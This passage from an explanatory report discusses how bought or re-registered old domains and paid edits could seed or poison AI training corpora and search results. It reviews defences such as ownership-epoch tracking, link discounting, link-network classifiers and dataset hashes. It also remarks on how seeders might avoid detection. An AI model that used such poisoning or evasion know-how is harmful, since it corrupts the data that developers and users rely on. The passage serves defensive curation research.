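At 10 cents a page, 200,000 pages would cost $20,000. If they all went on one site, a $2,700 domain would pay for itself if it raised their chance of survival by about 13%. The price of an old domain therefore probably doesn't deter large campaigns. Their planners may think a domain's history makes little difference to the readers they care about, or they may never have considered it.

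The Hanover Institute, an Israel-funded think tank run by the American advertising firm Piro, could certainly have afforded an old domain. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, and that a detection tool classified the three articles it checked as machine-written. The institute's site has a file meant to help language models read it. Piro's filings with the US government include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000 for audience research, scriptwriting, distribution and other services. A $2,700 domain would have added about 0.3% to that total. The article describes the site as newly launched and doesn't mention an old domain.

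Some clients do pay for standing in places that are hard for newcomers to enter. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) reports that partners at an elite firm ordered paid edits to the encyclopedia. Such an edit puts a client's text on a site that chatbots use as a key source and that developers often include in full in their training data. The price of an edit would be a better guide to the cost of seeding than the price of a domain at auction, but it is a private fee that no marketplace lists.

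None of these accounts reports that a seeder bought an aged domain, and the best-documented bulk buyer, Sable Squirrel, wants to attract football fans and gamblers. This is evidence against using auction prices to estimate the cost of seeding, but it is less conclusive because researchers find campaigns through features the sites share. Recorded Future found sites with the same registration dates and servers, and Bloomberg's reporters found three sites at the same internet address. A seeder who bought forty unrelated domains at auction over a year and hosted them separately would leave much less of a pattern.

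## Cancelling a reputation when its owner changes

A seller can charge for a domain's past only if somebody keeps rewarding that past after the sale. If every reader counted only what the present owner had earned, an old name would cost about as much as a new one, apart from the value of the name itself and any leftover traffic. Even an imperfect check for ownership changes lowers the price. If a domain's history is worth $2,000 to a buyer, and a check detects 80% of sales and cancels the history each time, the history is worth only $400 on average.

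To apply this principle, a corpus curator needs to know when the present owner took over and the date of each page and link that might earn the domain credit. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ownership epoch" for a period in which one holder controls a domain continuously. A curator could judge each epoch separately. The old policy posts on samefacts.com belong to one epoch and the sports streams to a later one, so a curator who blocked the whole domain would lose the policy posts too.

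### Dating the change of owner

Infoblox counts re-registrations by looking for known domains with new creation dates, and a curator could do the same with an archive of old crawls. If Common Crawl captured a page from a domain in 2016 and the registry now lists a creation date in 2023, the domain must have become available in between. Registries for generic top-level domains have to provide creation dates, so the lookup is simple.

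Like Infoblox's count, the test misses names auctioned before deletion, which probably include many of the most expensive ones, and names under the many country registries that don't publish creation dates. The registrant's name would settle many of these cases, but privacy services often hide it. Infoblox also looked at changes of registrar and name server (the machine that directs traffic for a domain), and found the same patterns under very different kinds of ownership.

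A domain can also get a new registration date without changing owners. Carlini and colleagues searched the CC3M image dataset for domains that had new registration dates and no longer served the original files. Two of these domains still had the same owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues reconstruct ownership epochs automatically from registration lookups, the daily lists of active names that many registries share, and their own daily scans. If a domain disappears for 80 days or more, they assume that the registry deleted it, because expiry and deletion take about that long. A new registration date also starts a new epoch, even without a gap. They have collected 149 million successful lookups covering 113 million domains.

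Their method also misses sales without re-registration. Lookups for German .de names don't give a date, and Estonia's .ee has no lookup service of the kind they use. They chose settings that would miss some changes to avoid false alarms, but they were still trying to get a registry's own records to measure the method's accuracy.

### Comparing old pages with new ones

A sudden change in a site's topic, language or structure can reveal a sale that did not change the domain's creation date. An English policy blog that becomes a Vietnamese football site changes in all three ways, and a curator could detect this by comparing successive crawls, without consulting a registry.

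Honest sites change too. Carlini and colleagues compared copies of the LAION-400M images from November 2021 and April 2022 and found that at least one image had changed on 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains. They looked at a few thousand of the domains and found none that seemed malicious. Images are easier to change than a site's subject, so a test based on topic should raise fewer false alarms. But a company that rebrands, or a club that moves its site to new software, could still fail it. No published study seems to have measured how often that would happen.

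Checking both registration dates and image changes should reduce the errors. Carlini and colleagues searched the CC3M domains with more than ten images for any that had a new registration date and visibly different images. They found only one, which a speculator had bought and was using to return an advertisement in place of every picture. One case can't establish an error rate, but this stricter search avoided the two false alarms from comparing exact files.

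### Discounting links from before the sale

Once a curator knows when the owner changed, it can stop counting links from before that date. *Information retrieval based on historical data* (2005), the Google patent that Search Engine Roundtable quoted, proposes this remedy. Old crawls can show roughly when links were made. If a newspaper's link to a blog appears in a crawl from before the blog was sold, the newspaper was recommending the previous owner. Common Crawl could leave such links out when it rebuilds its graph.

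Discounting old links would also improve methods that spread trust from a few vetted sites. In the best-known example, *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed that experts check a small set of pages by hand and then use links to find other pages that are likely to be good. The calculation resembles PageRank, except that the random surfer jumps only to the vetted pages. In tests on the AltaVista search index, the method filtered out spam from a significant part of the web, starting from fewer than 200 good sites.

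TrustRank alone doesn't detect a sale. In the earlier example of the newspaper, the blog and the shop, if experts have vetted only the newspaper and the chance of a jump is 15%, the shop's trust score is 0.163 before its owner buys the blog's domain. After the purchase it rises to 0.281, because the newspaper's old link now leads to a page that links only to the shop. If the calculation leaves out links older than the purchase, the shop's score falls to zero, because no chain of newer links leads to it from a vetted site.

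Cancelling a domain's reputation when its owner changes is harsh if the new owner deserves the old links. Suppose two conservation charities merge, and the new organisation re-registers a domain that one of them had let lapse. A newspaper that had linked to the old charity might be happy to recommend the merged one, but it has no reason to edit an article whose link still leads to the right place.

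### Recognising link networks

Links reveal private blog networks, so a curator can look for them without knowing who owns each site. Van Goethem and colleagues built a two-step classifier whose first step uses 18 features of a site's content, such as how many words its link texts contain, how popular the linked sites are and how similar its pages look. They trained and tested it on 1,277 sites they had labelled by hand, 302 of which belonged to networks. With content features alone, 87.7% of the sites it flagged were network sites (its precision), and it found 73.8% of all the network sites (its recall).

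The second step looks at what the suspected network sites have in common, treating every site they link to as a possible customer. Its features include how many possible customers each site links to and how many other suspected network sites link to the same ones. A network site can look like an ordinary blog on its own, but it has to link to customers, who usually buy links from several sites at once. With these link features, precision rose to 98.5% and recall to 98.4%.

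The classifier flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 candidate sites. Van Goethem and colleagues checked a tenth of the results by hand and found six errors among the flagged sites they checked (1.7%) and none among the unflagged ones.

The search for these candidates followed links outwards from 50 known network sites. The researchers labelled the first 1,027 sites it found, then started a second round from the 252 network sites among them. That round produced the 52,777 candidates. Such a search finds far more network sites than a random sample of the web would.

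The same classifier would have a higher share of false alarms among the sites it flagged on the open web. If 1.7% of the flagged sites were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about one ordinary site in 800. Suppose one site in 1,000 on the open web belongs to a network. Among a million sites, the classifier would find about 980 of the 1,000 network sites and wrongly flag more than 1,200 others, so over half of the flagged sites would be ordinary. It might do even worse in practice, because the link features work best when the data include many sites from the same network.

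The data are also old. The researchers crawled the candidates in September 2017, and several features rely on Alexa's popularity ranking, which no longer exists. They suggest the Tranco ranking as a possible replacement, but there seems to be no newer public test of the classifier. A curator would have to retrain it, and it would still detect only sites that sell links. A seeder's site may never sell any.

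### Hashes for datasets that list addresses

Several image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image. The hash changes if the file changes at all. The makers compute it when they first collect the image, and anyone who later downloads the image discards it if its hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues proposed this defence, which doesn't require anyone to know who owns a domain.

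The hash check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, which dates from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the images still available, even if most sites had only resized or re-encoded them.

Hashes are even less practical for material that changes constantly. Ferdman and Nikiforakis (2025), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, cite a daily crawl of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of scripts had static content. A hash check would also fail on an article whose page carries a changing list of related stories. Hashes also can't help a curator judge a page that nobody has approved before. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original copy to compare with, and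 that decisions about which domains to trust are "ad-hoc at best".

### Running the checks automatically

Security researchers have already automated several checks of this kind. In *DomainDynamics*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2024) compare using outdated security ratings to judging a new restaurant by reviews of the one that closed. They give two examples from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of security scanners. Some scanners still flagged one domain as malicious after it had changed hands and gone offline. Most rated another clean because of its legitimate past, although its new owner was using it for attacks.

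Their system builds a timeline for each domain from changes in its registration, name-server records and security certificates, then estimates the risk at any date. In a test with more than 85,000 malicious domains, it identified 82.58% of those that attackers would use within seven days, and wrongly flagged 0.41% of harmless domains. It predicts malware and phishing, though, so it might not flag a new owner who published only essays. It also relies on commercial databases of past records, which a small curation team may be unable to afford.

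*DomainHarvester* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) describes a system that tries to list trustworthy sites that few people visit. The system starts from the websites of 2,000 large companies, follows their links and checks the linked domains every week for signs of change or neglect. In the last week of the experiment, it checked 103,255 domains and rejected 1,498 for the following reasons, counting each domain once.

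| Reason for rejection | Domains |
|---|---|
| Expired security certificate | 671 |
| Name servers changed or disappeared | 519 |
| Site could not be reached | 141 |
| Domain parked, or recently parked | 126 |
| More than half of its links from the company sites gone | 41 |

None of these signs proves that a domain has a new owner. At this weekly rate, about a quarter of domains would change their name servers and fail that check within a year, if no domain changed twice. Many of those domains would only have moved to another hosting company.

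The weekly checks removed only 1.5% of the domains, but the next step removed most of the rest. The researchers trained a classifier on the rejected domains and used it to exclude others that looked similar. Its precision was 92.6% and its recall 82.7%, but they deliberately set it to exclude a domain at the slightest doubt, which left only 13,640 on the list. The excluded domains included the sites of past conferences and defunct companies, which may contain good text. A parallel list based on Japanese companies shrank from 46,385 domains to 2,703 in a single week. This caution may suit a security team that wants a list of safe sites, but a curator who followed it would discard many small, honest sites.

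A simpler rule could cover many re-registered names. A system built by So and colleagues checks outside material before a visitor's browser loads it, and one of its rules blocks recently registered domains. They note that administrators could adapt this rule to detect domains that had expired and been re-registered. The whole system adds hundreds of milliseconds to the first page load. A curator could work much more slowly, since each domain would need only one check per crawl.

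Repeating the check matters most for lists of approved sources. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues studied Maven Central, a public library of Java software where publishers prove once that they control a domain and can then publish under its name. The proof was out of date for 4,842 of 31,853 publisher names, or 15%, because the domain had since expired or changed hands. In 214 cases, somebody had published new software after the domain was re-registered. Most lapses came shortly after an anniversary of the domain's registration, so the researchers suggest that a yearly check would be most efficient. A list of approved publishers for a training corpus would probably go out of date in the same way.

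### The cost to honest heirs

Many people take over old domains honestly, so a change of owner is weak evidence of abuse. In the link-network study, up to 48% of the ordinary candidates had an earlier owner. Excluding every candidate with an earlier owner would have removed up to about 26,500 sites, nearly nine in ten of them ordinary.

Resetting a domain's reputation does much less harm than excluding the domain. After a reset, an honest new owner can earn links and pass text filters on the same terms as the owner of a new domain. The merged charity would lose some priority in the crawl, but its reports could still enter the corpus. A curator could prevent even that loss by cancelling old links only when both the owner and the subject had changed, so that a new owner who continued the previous owner's work would keep the links.

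Cancelling a domain's reputation when it changes hands would help some new owners. A small business may unknowingly register a name that criminals once used, and then find that it is still on blocklists. If curators removed entries that predate the current owner, the business's pages would no longer be blocked because of what the criminals did.

### What published pipelines check

None of the open text pipelines discussed earlier is reported to test for a change of owner. Their filters have little good reputation to cancel, because they don't rate a page higher for its domain's history. The date a domain changed owner would be more useful at the crawling stage, where old links still count, and for updating the blocklists that several pipelines use.

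Published training datasets use only one of these defences, the hash, and only for images. The check is optional in the most popular download program. Two older collections of face images already supplied hashes before Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes to other dataset makers. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found that only one per collection could check the hashes. For one of the two collections, the user had to run the check separately.
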